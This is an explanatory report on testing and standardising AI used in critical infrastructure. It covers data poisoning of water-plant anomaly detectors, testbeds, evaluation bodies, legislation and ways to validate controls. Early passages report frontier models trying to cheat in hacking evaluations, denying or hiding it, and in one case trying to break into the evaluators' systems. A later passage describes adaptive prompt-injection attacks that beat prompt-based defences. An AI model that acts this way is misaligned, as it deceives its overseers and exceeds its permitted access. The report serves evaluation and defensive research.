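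CAISSI has also worked on hidden tests with a private company, Scale. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, their first joint benchmark has 600 chemistry questions and relies on held-out data, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Even with hidden data, scores become less reliable when suppliers can submit repeatedly. If a supplier submits 20 slightly different models and advertises the best score, that score partly reflects luck, so the testers need to limit submissions and replace the data from time to time.

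### Models that cheat

A model can also make a test result unreliable by cheating, which Hamin and Edelman define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers have implemented it. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models searched the internet for the answers. In at least 0.3% of the logs, a model succeeded by cheating.

In 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counted attempts to cheat rather than successes, and found far more. AISI gave models hacking tasks in simulated environments with rules and a defined scope, and never prompted them to cheat. A second language model read the full record of each run and flagged any action that broke the rules or went outside the scope. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed using examples of cheating that people had found by hand.

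The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the runs were independent, the confidence interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 17%, so the order of the three OpenAI models may well be due to chance. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. It calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases.

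Asking the models what they had done was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of cases.

AISI also reviews the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. That assurance is reasonable, but nobody can count cheating that both the monitor and the reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers find 50 cheating runs and the monitor catches 40 of them, or 80%. If the monitor flags 12% of all runs and every flag is correct, the corrected cheating rate is 12% / 0.8 = 15%. But the known cases are probably easier to spot than the missed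 ones, so the true rate could be higher.

NIST suggests that, before a run, testers state every rule they will enforce, remove files that reveal the answer, and stop agents from editing anything the scoring program uses. NIST now runs coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because some internet use is legitimate there and a total ban could lead testers to underestimate what a model can do. On an industrial testbed, the scoring program should read the water level from a separate sensor on its own wire. Otherwise, an agent could pass by falsifying the level reading without moving any water.

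Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable. In one AISI case, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

NIST found it useful to review transcripts by starting with an oversensitive monitor, having people check what it flagged, and then tightening the rules. Combining several models' verdicts made the results steadier, and giving the models the intended solution reduced false alarms.

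A test method must also specify how to score runs in which the agent cheated. If an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs but cheats in eight of those 40, counting the eight as failures gives a success rate of 32%. Discarding them gives 32 out of 92, or 35%. Neither is clearly right, because the agent might have succeeded in some of the eight without cheating, so the laboratory should report the number of cheating runs as well as the score.

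### Weak attackers

A low attack success rate can result from a strong defence or a weak attack. If an agent fails all 59 attempts to get past a firewall, its true success rate is below 5% by the table above. But if the same agent also fails 59 times with the firewall switched off, the test provides no evidence about the firewall. Every test of a defence therefore needs an undefended version that the attacker can beat.

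A test also needs to bring out the attacking model's full ability, a process evaluators call elicitation. This can mean giving the model better tools, a larger budget, clearer instructions or more attempts. A laboratory could keep doubling the agent's budget until the success rate stops rising. If the rate is still rising when the money runs out, the final figure is a lower bound on what an attacker could do. For numerical attacks on a classifier, the equivalent is to try several methods and report the most damaging result. On Idaho's reactor models, for example, the many-step attack did far more damage than the one-step version.

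Official guidance on this question is limited. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards. It also refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2, for the additional problems of testing agents, such as their reliability and the software around them.

Tests of agents working alone also leave out people who use AI for help, like the intruder in Monterrey. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for the help that a model adds to a person's existing knowledge. To measure it, a laboratory could give half of its volunteers an AI model and the other half only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group reach the PLC. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a first draft of practices for such evaluations, released on 24 November 2026 and open for comment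 until 22 February 2027.

### What simulators leave out

Whether a testbed result holds in a real plant depends heavily on the simulator's physics and timing. Suppose an attacker tries to overflow a small treatment tank. The outlet is closed, the water is rising by 5 millimetres a second, and an interlock starts closing the inlet valve when the water is 200 millimetres below the rim. In a simulator whose valves close instantly, the interlock always stops the attack. A real valve might take 90 seconds to close. If the flow falls steadily during that time, the water rises by another 90 × 5 / 2 = 225 millimetres, so the tank overflows and the attack succeeds every time.

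A testbed that leaves out physics can miss the damage an attack does. The Aurora test wrecked a generator by reconnecting it when it was out of step with the grid. A simulator that modelled the circuit breakers but not the rotor would have shown the power going off and on, but no damage.

Engineers can check a simulator by feeding it the pump and valve commands from a few weeks of a real plant's records and comparing the simulated levels and delays with the recorded ones. They should include some disturbances, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, because a simulator can match normal operation well and still be wrong under other conditions. They can then vary whatever they are unsure of to see whether the result changes. In the tank example, it changes when the valve takes longer than 80 seconds to close, so the engineers only need to measure the closing time accurately enough to tell whether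 it is above or below 80 seconds. If they can't, they can connect the real valve and controller to the simulated tank.

More realistic testbeds are usually less repeatable or cover a narrower range of attacks. Bitzki and colleagues compare eight testbeds, including their own. One simulates about 50 electrical substations but offers only four attacks. Another connects real grid hardware to a large simulation, and they rate its reproducibility as low. Their own offers 60 attack scenarios on cheap computers, but none uses an industrial protocol, and they don't claim to reproduce a working organisation's network. They have an interest in the result of the comparison, but the trade-off is plausible. A laboratory can do hundreds of runs on a simulator and a few dozen on physical equipment. The physical runs should include some attacks that appeared harmless in simulation, to catch errors that a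 utility would otherwise discover for itself.

The most direct way to check whether a testbed's result transfers is to test the laboratory's prediction at a working plant. For an anomaly detector, this can be done safely. Suppose the laboratory predicts an alarm within 40 minutes when the level reading drifts by 10 centimetres an hour. Engineers at the waterworks copy the live readings, add the drift to the copy and send it only to the detector, while the PLC continues to receive the true level. If the alarm takes three hours, the laboratory's figure doesn't hold for that plant. An attacking agent is too dangerous to test on live pumps, so the nearest equivalent is to test it on a spare PLC in a workshop, running the plant's own program and connected to a simulated water tower.

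## How does a test result become a standard, and whom does it bind?

If the check at the waterworks confirms the laboratory's prediction, a committee can write a clause, a requirement specific enough to audit. The testbed can supply part of the clause, but the rest depends on how much risk people will accept. Nobody has to follow the clause unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

### From a poisoned alarm to a draft clause

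In the earlier example, an attacker who added 102 large residuals to the 10,000 normal ones could choose the alarm threshold of the water company's anomaly detector. A laboratory that demonstrated this on a testbed might propose the clause below, whose numbers are all illustrative.

| Part | Draft wording | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | Detectors that retrain on plant readings and warn staff before a tank overflows | Judgement about which failures matter |
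| Attacker assumed | Can falsify one sensor's readings, including stored ones, up to 2% of the training data | Judgement, helped by incident reports |
| Test method | Train on clean data and run a random set of attacks. Add the false readings that do the most damage, retrain in the usual way and repeat the attacks | Testbed |
| Metric | Share of attacks that raise an alarm at least two hours before an overflow, and false alarms per week | Testbed, with a time limit from the operator |
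| Pass level | At least 90% after poisoning, with 95% confidence, and at most one false alarm a week | Judgement |
| Evidence to keep | Both sets of training data, software versions, settings and the result of every run | What a second laboratory needs to repeat the test |

The two-hour margin depends on the plant. The pump stops when the reported level reaches 4 metres, and the tower overflows at 5. If an attacker makes the reported level fall a further 10 centimetres behind the real one each hour, the pump can overfill the tower after ten hours. A crew that needs two hours to reach the pump house must therefore get the alarm within eight hours.

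Suppose the detector predicts the level from the flow meters, so that the residual grows at the same rate. If the attacker has raised the threshold to 60 centimetres, the alarm sounds after six hours and the detector passes. At 90 centimetres it sounds after nine hours, which is too late. A laboratory that tested only the 60-centimetre case would approve a detector that an attacker could defeat by raising the threshold further, so the clause requires testing with the false readings that do the most damage.

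The limit on the attacker matters even more. The 102 false values make up about 1% of the enlarged training set, and at one reading a minute an intruder can insert them in less than two hours. If the committee allowed the attacker only 0.5% of the data, a detector with no defence would resist this attack, but the committee would be assuming that someone finds and removes the intruder within an hour. The intrusion at the Monterrey utility lasted from December to February, although the attacker never reached the operational systems. A testbed can measure how detection falls as the share of false data rises, but not how long intruders will stay.

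### Where the pass level comes from

A committee can work backwards to a pass level from the number of overflows that people will tolerate:

$$f\times m\times s\le r\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le\frac{r}{f\,s}$$

Here $f$ is the number of attempts a year to overflow the tower, $m$ is the share of attacks that the detector misses, $s$ is the chance that an independent cut-off switch also fails, and $r$ is the tolerable number of overflows a year. With one attempt every 50 years ($f=0.02$), a switch that fails 5% of the time and a tolerance of one overflow in 10,000 years, $m$ can be at most 0.0001 / (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.1, so the detector must catch at least 90% of attacks.

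If attempts are ten times as frequent, it must catch 99%. If attempts stay at the original rate and the town would accept one overflow in 2,000 years, catching 50% is enough. A testbed can measure $m$ and $s$. Incident reports give only a rough value for $f$, and the people who would live with the flooding and pay to prevent it should choose $r$.

The requirement for 95% confidence also leaves a choice of how many attacks to run and how many misses to allow. A detector can meet it by catching all 29 of 29 attacks, because one that catches only 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. But a good detector that catches 97% would fail the same test 59% of the time. Allowing one miss in 46 attacks rejects weak detectors just as reliably and passes the good one about 60% of the time. More runs would improve its chances further but would add to the cost of testing.

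The draft clause requires a result and lets the supplier choose how to achieve it, such as by screening the training data or comparing two sensors. A committee could instead prescribe one control, such as a fixed ceiling of 50 centimetres on the alarm threshold. An auditor can check that in minutes, which suits a small water company with no access to a laboratory. But the ceiling would do nothing against an attacker who shifts the detector's baseline for normal readings over several rounds of retraining, as in the experiments on the Singapore plant's data. A sensible compromise would be to test a few simple controls thoroughly and let small utilities adopt any that pass, without repeating the tests.

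In the United States, the next step is usually to take the result to a private standards body. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a group within NIST's AI Consortium that will write "zero drafts" of standards for testing AI and submit them to such bodies. A zero draft is an early text for a committee to revise. A laboratory with a working poisoning test could contribute it to the group, and the standards body's members would then debate which attacker the test should assume and what score counts as a pass.

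### What existing documents ask for

No existing standard or law seems to contain a test like this one, though several come close to parts of it.

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) sorts desired outcomes under three headings: Secure, Defend and Thwart. These cover AI as a component, a defender and an attacker, respectively. Each outcome has a priority from 1 to 3 under each heading. Protecting stored data has priority 1 under both Secure and Defend, partly because of the risk of poisoning. Keeping clean backups of training data has priority 2 under Secure and 3 under Defend. The draft gives no procedure for measuring whether a poisoned detector still works.

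Protecting data in transit is only priority 3 under all three headings, with the advice that standard practices apply. At a plant with unauthenticated Modbus, an attacker can falsify readings on their way to the database, and protecting them afterwards won't help. The low priority may be right for an office, where encryption is routine, but the final profile would serve plants better if it ranked protection in transit higher for detectors that retrain on live readings.

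NIST (2026) reported receiving more than 1,400 comments on the draft. It was still reviewing them in mid-November 2026, according to the project's renamed web page, *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including predictive models. Federal agencies must already use that catalogue, so the adapted controls could apply to a federally run dam sooner than to a private water company.

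A second NIST profile will deal specifically with infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note from April, proposes guidance on defining terms, setting requirements and testing AI in IT and OT. One of its examples is a plant monitoring system that is hardened against adversarial input and watched for conditions in which it has not been verified. The water company's detector would fit that description well. But the note contains no test, and no later draft appears to be public.

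The principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 are the most specific to OT. They advise operators to test AI before relying on it, keep people in charge of safety decisions and plan for the model to fail. An operator can follow all of this advice without knowing how many poisoned readings its detector can withstand.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, offers a better model for defining the clause's attacker. It divides a plant into zones and defines four security levels by the threat each should withstand, from accidental misuse at level 1 to a highly motivated team with extensive resources and specialist skills at level 4. Its main technical requirements, which cover matters such as authentication and software integrity, predate the present wave of AI, and companion documents explain how to check a product against them. A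 committee could add to each level a limit on how much data the attacker is assumed to be able to poison. For example, a level 2 attacker might control one sensor for an hour, and a level 4 attacker several sensors for months.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the grid, and US regulators can fine companies more than $1 million a day for breaking them. CIP-015, which regulators approved in 2025, requires utilities to look for anomalous traffic inside their protected networks and to guard the data they collect for this against unauthorised changes. The second duty is close to a rule against poisoning, but it applies to network traffic rather than to readings such as water levels or voltages, and it sets no detection rate. CIP-010 requires operators of the most important systems to actively assess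 their vulnerabilities at least every three years, either in a test environment that models the live system or, with great care, on the live system itself. A test for poisoned detectors could become part of that assessment without a new kind of regulation.

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for AI security, is based on a British code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal, and it requires developers to test models and systems for security before release. It applies to many kinds of AI and does not specify which tests to use or what results count as passing.

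The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the detailed technical standards were late. Once the EU has accepted the official standards, a supplier that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. Any pass level in those standards could therefore matter a great deal in practice, even though the act doesn't set one.

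The act's introductory notes exclude components used only for cybersecurity. A detector sold to warn of overflows from any cause could therefore count as a high-risk safety component, but the same software sold only to detect intruders would not, even though a poisoned threshold would make both miss what they are meant to detect.

| Document | Closest thing to a test | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
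| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Outcomes that an organisation can assess | Nobody |
| NIST infrastructure profile (concept note) | A promise to support testing | Nobody |
| CISA and partners' principles | Advice to test before live use | Nobody |
| IEC 62443 | Methods for checking a product's controls | Companies whose contracts or national laws require it |
| NERC CIP | Regular vulnerability assessments | Owners and operators of the main North American power grid |
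| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security testing before release | Companies that adopt it or whose contracts require it |
| EU AI Act | The supplier's own assessment of conformity | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems, from December 2027 |

An American water company doesn't have to follow any document in the table unless a contract or state law requires it to. Federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their computer systems, but it doesn't prescribe controls for AI.

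The documents also bind different parties. NERC's rules bind the utility and reach suppliers only through its contracts. The EU act puts most duties on the supplier, while the company using the system must follow the instructions, monitor it and keep its logs. Binding only one party is not enough for poisoned alarms, because the supplier chooses how the detector sets its threshold and the water company controls the readings used to retrain it. A good clause would have the supplier prove that the detector tolerates a stated amount of false data, and the water company show that an intruder is unlikely to get more than that into the training set.

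### Who could develop the tests?

CAISSI, the centre for evaluating advanced AI, has testing experience but few resources. In May 2026, under its former name, CAISI, it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow classified testing, and any improvements companies make afterwards are voluntary. This work mostly concerns what an advanced model can do, for instance as an attacker. CAISSI would need different equipment and staff to test whether a small model at a pump house can resist poisoning.

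The centre's annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, though NIST still issues general guidance. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while defenders think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both effects are possible, but a standards committee can't check unpublished results, whoever the centre's staff report to.

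The Department of Energy has the physical laboratories that NIST lacks. In 2024 the two signed an agreement to cooperate on AI safety research, testing and evaluation (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2024). Ten of the department's national laboratories, including Idaho and Lawrence Livermore, also joined the CAISSI-led taskforce on national security risks, whose subjects include critical infrastructure (U.S. Department of Energy, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, 2024).

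According to NIST, a separate agreement announced in August 2026 commits it and the department's Office of Science to using AI to speed up research in areas such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials. The agreement is part of the Genesis Mission, a government programme that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It would not provide the joint testbeds that the TEST AI Act called for.

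The same announcement describes a centre that NIST runs with MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks. Over two years, it aims to develop AI agents that detect and repair attacks very quickly on power grids, water treatment plants and other systems. Engineers there will need to know whether an attacker can stop those agents from detecting attacks, so they might develop useful tests. But the centre's main task is to deliver products to industry, so another laboratory should check whether those products work.

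Under an executive order of 2 June, the White House had by August 2026 completed a framework for its own tests of whether advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Companies can choose whether to take part. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

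The government can reasonably keep the exact hacking tasks secret. But if it also withholds the attacker's starting access and the scoring rules, a standards committee can't tell whether the tests are relevant to a water plant.

In Europe, AI-EFFECT comes closer to a shared testbed for infrastructure. Digital Watch's *AI-EFFECT builds EU testing facility for AI in critical energy infrastructure* describes an EU-funded network of existing laboratories with centres in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal. The network aims to provide standard test environments, repeatable methods and certification procedures. The German centre is building a realistic model of a power distribution system to compare AI with conventional engineering methods for managing congestion. The Dutch centre is adding AI to an experimental grid control room, and the Danish centre tests AI that coordinates electricity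 with district heating.

Most of this work tests whether AI performs well, and the published description includes no poisoning or evasion tests. But an attack test needs the same performance baseline. Researchers who have measured how well a model manages congestion with genuine readings could falsify some of those readings and measure the change in performance. If they did so before December 2027, suppliers would have a method to use when the EU's duties begin.

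### Two bills in the House

Two House bills would give NIST more of this work. Neither would bind utilities.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 27 April 2026. The bill would give NIST's AI centre a legal basis for six years, with up to $10 million for 2027. The centre could evaluate AI systems, study how they withstand adversarial attacks and support voluntary standards. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment simulating real-world conditions", a description that fits a testbed well.

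The bill also would not require companies to share data with the centre, nor would it give the centre any enforcement power. Federal, state, local and tribal agencies could not use information a company had shared to regulate that company. If a supplier disclosed that its detector had failed the poisoning test, a state drinking water regulator would need evidence from another source before acting.

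The House sent the bill to seven committees, and none appears to have voted on it. The science committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill would also establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The same day, the committee approved a bill under which NIST would set up a voluntary programme to track AI vulnerabilities. A record of detectors that had failed in use could help a standards committee choose realistic attacks.

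The AI Cyber Defense Act is closer to the subject of poisoned alarms because it covers AI that defends infrastructure. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced it on 22 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, NIST would have 180 days after enactment to set up a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators. It would have to publish the roundtable's voluntary standards and best practices within another year. The bill also asks for standards against distillation, in which an outsider extracts valuable capabilities from an advanced model, but sets no deadline for them. The House referred the bill to the science committee. Like the other House bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

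### Voluntary or binding?

Harrigan argues that the companies that develop AI should work directly with the people who defend power grids, hospitals and financial systems. A good test needs both the supplier's knowledge of how its detector retrains and the operator's knowledge of how fast the tank fills. H.R. 8516 would keep shared information from regulators, which may also make suppliers more willing to admit failures. But the operators most in need of help are often the least able to send someone to a roundtable.

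President Trump has asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". In an accord signed at the White House in September, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their tools from hacking systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Public test methods could be useful to these auditors. However, by early November the government had not said how it would monitor the companies, and the accord does not bind a water company or the supplier of its anomaly detector.

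Supporters of voluntary standards also say that these standards can keep up with the technology. NIST's voluntary Cyber AI Profile partly weakens this claim, because it was still a preliminary draft eleven months after publication. A better argument is that voluntary standards are easier to correct. If a regulator had required high point-adjusted F1 scores, suppliers would have had to pursue a number that random detectors can achieve, and changing the rule might have taken years. A laboratory can correct a voluntary method as soon as someone finds the flaw.

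The main argument for binding rules is that many utilities don't follow voluntary ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this case in 2023, when it told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from two water industry associations, arguing that the agency had bypassed proper rulemaking procedure and overburdened small systems. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The opponents raised serious objections about cost and procedure, but they did not solve the original problem. Most of the water systems in the survey that Tudor cited in 2025 still fell short of basic practices.

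Another argument, made by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), is that markets provide too little security because much of the harm from a failure falls on people other than the buyer and seller. A water company that saves money on a weak detector does not bear the full cost of a closed hospital or a flooded street. This argument is strongest when many utilities share a model, because each utility has little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits the others.

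The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which a federal agency crashes into walls before publishing the data and setting national safety standards. Testing first gives the agency its own measurements to justify its rules. The comparison is weaker for cybersecurity because attackers, unlike walls, change tactics to get past whatever the test covers. A binding AI standard would therefore need a regular schedule for replacing the attacks used in its tests.

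A voluntary standard can also become binding in practice. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators and others could use NIST's voluntary profile as a benchmark for diligence. A court or insurer might then ask why a company had ignored it. KPMG sells compliance advice, so it has an interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible. This mechanism works poorly for a small utility, which may learn what others expected of it only after an attack.

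The American Water Works Association was one of the groups that opposed the EPA in court, but it has backed bills to create an organisation in which water utilities would write binding cybersecurity standards for the EPA to approve, much as NERC does for the grid. These standards would probably be more practical than ones written entirely by the government, though utilities might set easy pass levels for themselves.

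A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring the test before requiring a passing score. For the first few years, large utilities and suppliers of shared models would have to run the poisoning test and report their results confidentially. If most detectors caught 95% of attacks after poisoning, a 90% requirement would be easy to defend. If most caught 40%, utilities would need better detectors, or interlocks that work without them, before the regulator could reasonably punish anyone for failing.

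## How could one show that a standard reduces the risk?

A regulator should know whether passing the poisoning test makes a town safer before it punishes anyone for failing. A detector can meet every clause of the standard and still miss an attack that the standards committee never considered. The most direct way to check whether the standard reduces the risk is to attack the same system with and without the required security controls and compare how often the attackers succeed.

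### Attacking the same plant with and without the controls

Suppose a draft standard requires the water company to put a firewall between the office and the pump house, sign its training data, and have an operator confirm every new pump limit. A laboratory builds two copies of the company's network, each with a real PLC and simulated water. One copy has the three controls, and the other has the security a typical utility has now. Almost any standard would look effective compared with a network that had no passwords.

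The laboratory publishes its plan before the first attack. The plan sets the starting points, the attackers' goals, the time limit, the number of attacks and the criteria for success. Without a published plan, the researchers could quietly drop a scenario in which the controls failed, or stop as soon as the figures looked convincing.

The attackers should be people or AI agents that had no part in writing the standard, since the people who wrote it will tend to think of attacks they already know how to stop. Human attackers learn the plant as they go, so half should start with the protected copy and half with the unprotected one. AI agents can avoid this problem by starting each run with no memory of the last. Whoever scores the runs should read the water level without knowing which copy it came from.

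Say the attackers succeed in 24 of 40 attacks without the controls and 10 of 40 with them. The success rate falls from 60% to 25%, a reduction of 35 percentage points. The 95% interval is

$$0.60-0.25\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{40}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{40}}\;=\;0.35\pm0.20$$

or about 15 to 55 points. The whole interval is above zero, so the controls very probably helped against these attackers. If the number of attempts at real plants stayed the same, successful attacks would fall by 58% (35/60).

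### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can also read a published standard and learn what to expect. In a second round, the laboratory therefore lets them study the controls before they attack. They might notice that the operator approves small changes without much thought, and raise the pump's upper limit by 20 centimetres at a time. Six such steps would take the limit from 4 metres to 5.2, above the 5 metres at which the tower overflows.

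These attackers succeed in 18 of 40 attacks on the protected copy. Compared with the original 24 of 40, the reduction is now only 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to 37. The controls may still help, but the study no longer shows that they do. If the true reduction is 15 points, the laboratory would need about 170 attacks on each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

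That comparison is a little unfair to the standard, because the attackers had time to prepare for the protected copy but not for the unprotected one. The laboratory should give them the same time to prepare for both. If they then succeed in 30 of 40 attacks on the unprotected copy, the standard's benefit is clear again.

| Attackers | Without controls | With controls | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
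| No special preparation | 24 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 35 points (15 to 55) |
| Prepared for the protected copy only | 24 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 15 points (−7 to 37) |
| Prepared equally for both copies | 30 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 30 points (10 to 50) |

Experiments on prompt injection suggest that adaptation can do even more damage than in this example. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests two defences that change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. An automated attack that searched for weaknesses succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. Human attackers also succeeded 265 times against Spotlighting and 178 times against Prompt Sandwiching.

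*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. A language model generated the attacks and refined them over hundreds of rounds, based on the defender's responses. Every defence that relied on the defending model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was an output filter, ordinary program code that checks each answer before the user sees it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

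All those attacks came from one attacking system, so the figure is weak evidence of what a different attacker could do. A filter for a known secret is also easier to write than a filter for a bad decision about a pump. Still, the result supports using controls that work outside the model. The water company's nearest equivalent is the safe maximum programmed into the PLC, which would have stopped the six small steps as well as one large one.

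Developers can also train a model on attacks that worked against earlier versions. But according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a model trained this way may not resist attacks it has never seen, even in the same scenario. A laboratory that validates a standard should therefore keep some of its attacks secret from suppliers until the final test.

### What NIST's industrial testbed measured

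NIST began building a testbed for questions like these more than a decade ago. *An Industrial Control System Cybersecurity Performance Testbed* (Candell, Zimmerman and Stouffer, 2015) describes a plan to use it to validate the technical requirements of IEC 62443. The testbed combined a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, connected to real control hardware, with two small robots that move parts between mock machines. The engineers decided to study the side effects of security technology on the process first, arguing that it makes little sense to measure security before knowing them.

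They first simulated a generic security device, such as a firewall, between the chemical plant's sensors and its controller. At any moment the link to each sensor is either good or bad. A good link turns bad with probability $P$, and a bad one recovers with probability $R$. While the link is bad, the controller keeps using the last reading it received. If the state can change once per scan, then

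$$\text{share of time on old readings}=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad \text{average interruption}=\frac{1}{R}\ \text{scans}$$

The reactor's pressure departed significantly from normal when $P$ rose above 0.1 while $R$ stayed below 0.18. At those thresholds, the controller uses old readings 36% of the time, and at one scan a second the average interruption lasts about 5.6 seconds. Across more than 2,000 simulated scenarios, the pressure deviation reached about 25 kilopascals (one standard deviation). The plant shuts down at 3,000 kilopascals, so a deviation of that size would matter mainly to an operator who runs the reactor close to that limit.

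Fast recovery was very important. With $R$ above 0.5, operating costs were practically the same as without the device, however often the link failed. When costs did change, they sometimes fell. Candell and colleagues regarded this as a possible sign of a worse product, so a laboratory that tracked only costs could have mistaken a fault for a saving.

In *Cybersecurity Framework Manufacturing Profile Low Impact Level Example Implementations Guide*, Stouffer, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) then fitted the chemical testbed with real security products that a small manufacturer could buy or download. In each experiment, they ran the plant for four hours and recorded the network, the computers and the chemical process. The table shows some of the results.

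| Control | Network and computers | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules | No significant delay | No significant effect |
| Antivirus scan | Heavy processor load but no significant network delay | No significant effect |
| Scan to list connected devices | Slightly longer delays in part of the network | Product flow and reactor pressure slightly above the optimum, but within tolerance |
| Full backup | Much longer delays; in one case backups made up 99.6% of traffic | Slightly lower product flow; pressure overshot its normal level |
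| Encryption of the operator screen's log files | Higher processor and disk load but no significant network delay | The screen could not record new data |

These measurements are useful for choosing and scheduling controls. For example, an incremental backup, which copies only what has changed, lengthened delays only briefly. But one run per control is not enough to distinguish a small effect from ordinary variation. The experiments also measured only how much the controls disrupted the plant, not how many attacks they stopped.

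Stouffer and colleagues could not measure the effect of dividing the network into separate zones, one of the controls a standards committee would most want to know about, because the testbed already had separate zones when the project began. A validation study should therefore measure the plant before installing any controls.

### When a security control causes the accident

Stouffer and colleagues suspect that the pressure overshot during the full backup because the extra traffic delayed the readings and commands passing between the controller and the plant. This is plausible because a controller acting on old readings corrects for conditions that have already changed. If the pressure has begun to fall but the latest reading is still high, the controller keeps pushing it down and then has to push it back up. With a long enough delay, these swings can grow instead of dying away.

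A delay can also use up a safety margin and cause an accident without any attack. In the small treatment tank described earlier, the water rises by 5 millimetres a second and an interlock starts closing the inlet valve when the water is 200 millimetres below the rim. If the valve takes 76 seconds to close, the water rises another 190 millimetres and stops 10 millimetres below the rim. If the company then adds a device that encrypts the level reading and delays it by 3 seconds, the water rises 15 millimetres further and spills.

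The same delay would be harmless at the water tower, where the level changes over hours. Candell and colleagues similarly write that the chemical process is slow enough to tolerate some interruption, but that robotic assembly, fast conveyors and safety systems may not be.

Blocking a message can be worse than delaying it. Stouffer and colleagues warn that a badly written firewall rule can cut a legitimate connection and make the system fail. Some of these connections are brief and easy to overlook, so the engineers listed them all and tested the rules during a planned shutdown. The encryption experiment shows a less obvious danger, since a plant that stops recording data loses the evidence engineers need to investigate an attack or retrain a detector.

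A committee can set these accidents against the attacks that the controls prevent:

$$\text{net overflows prevented per year}=f\,(s_0-s_1)-a$$

Here $f$ is the number of attempted attacks a year, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the success rates without and with the controls, and $a$ is the number of accidental overflows the controls cause each year. With one attempt every 50 years and the 35-point reduction, the controls prevent 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007 overflows a year, or one every 143 years. If they also cause one accidental overflow a century, the town will have more overflows with the controls than without them.

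Engineers can measure the delay in a four-hour experiment and compare it with the plant's margin, which is 2 seconds in the treatment tank. An experiment that short will not reveal an accident that happens once a century.

### Do assessors agree?

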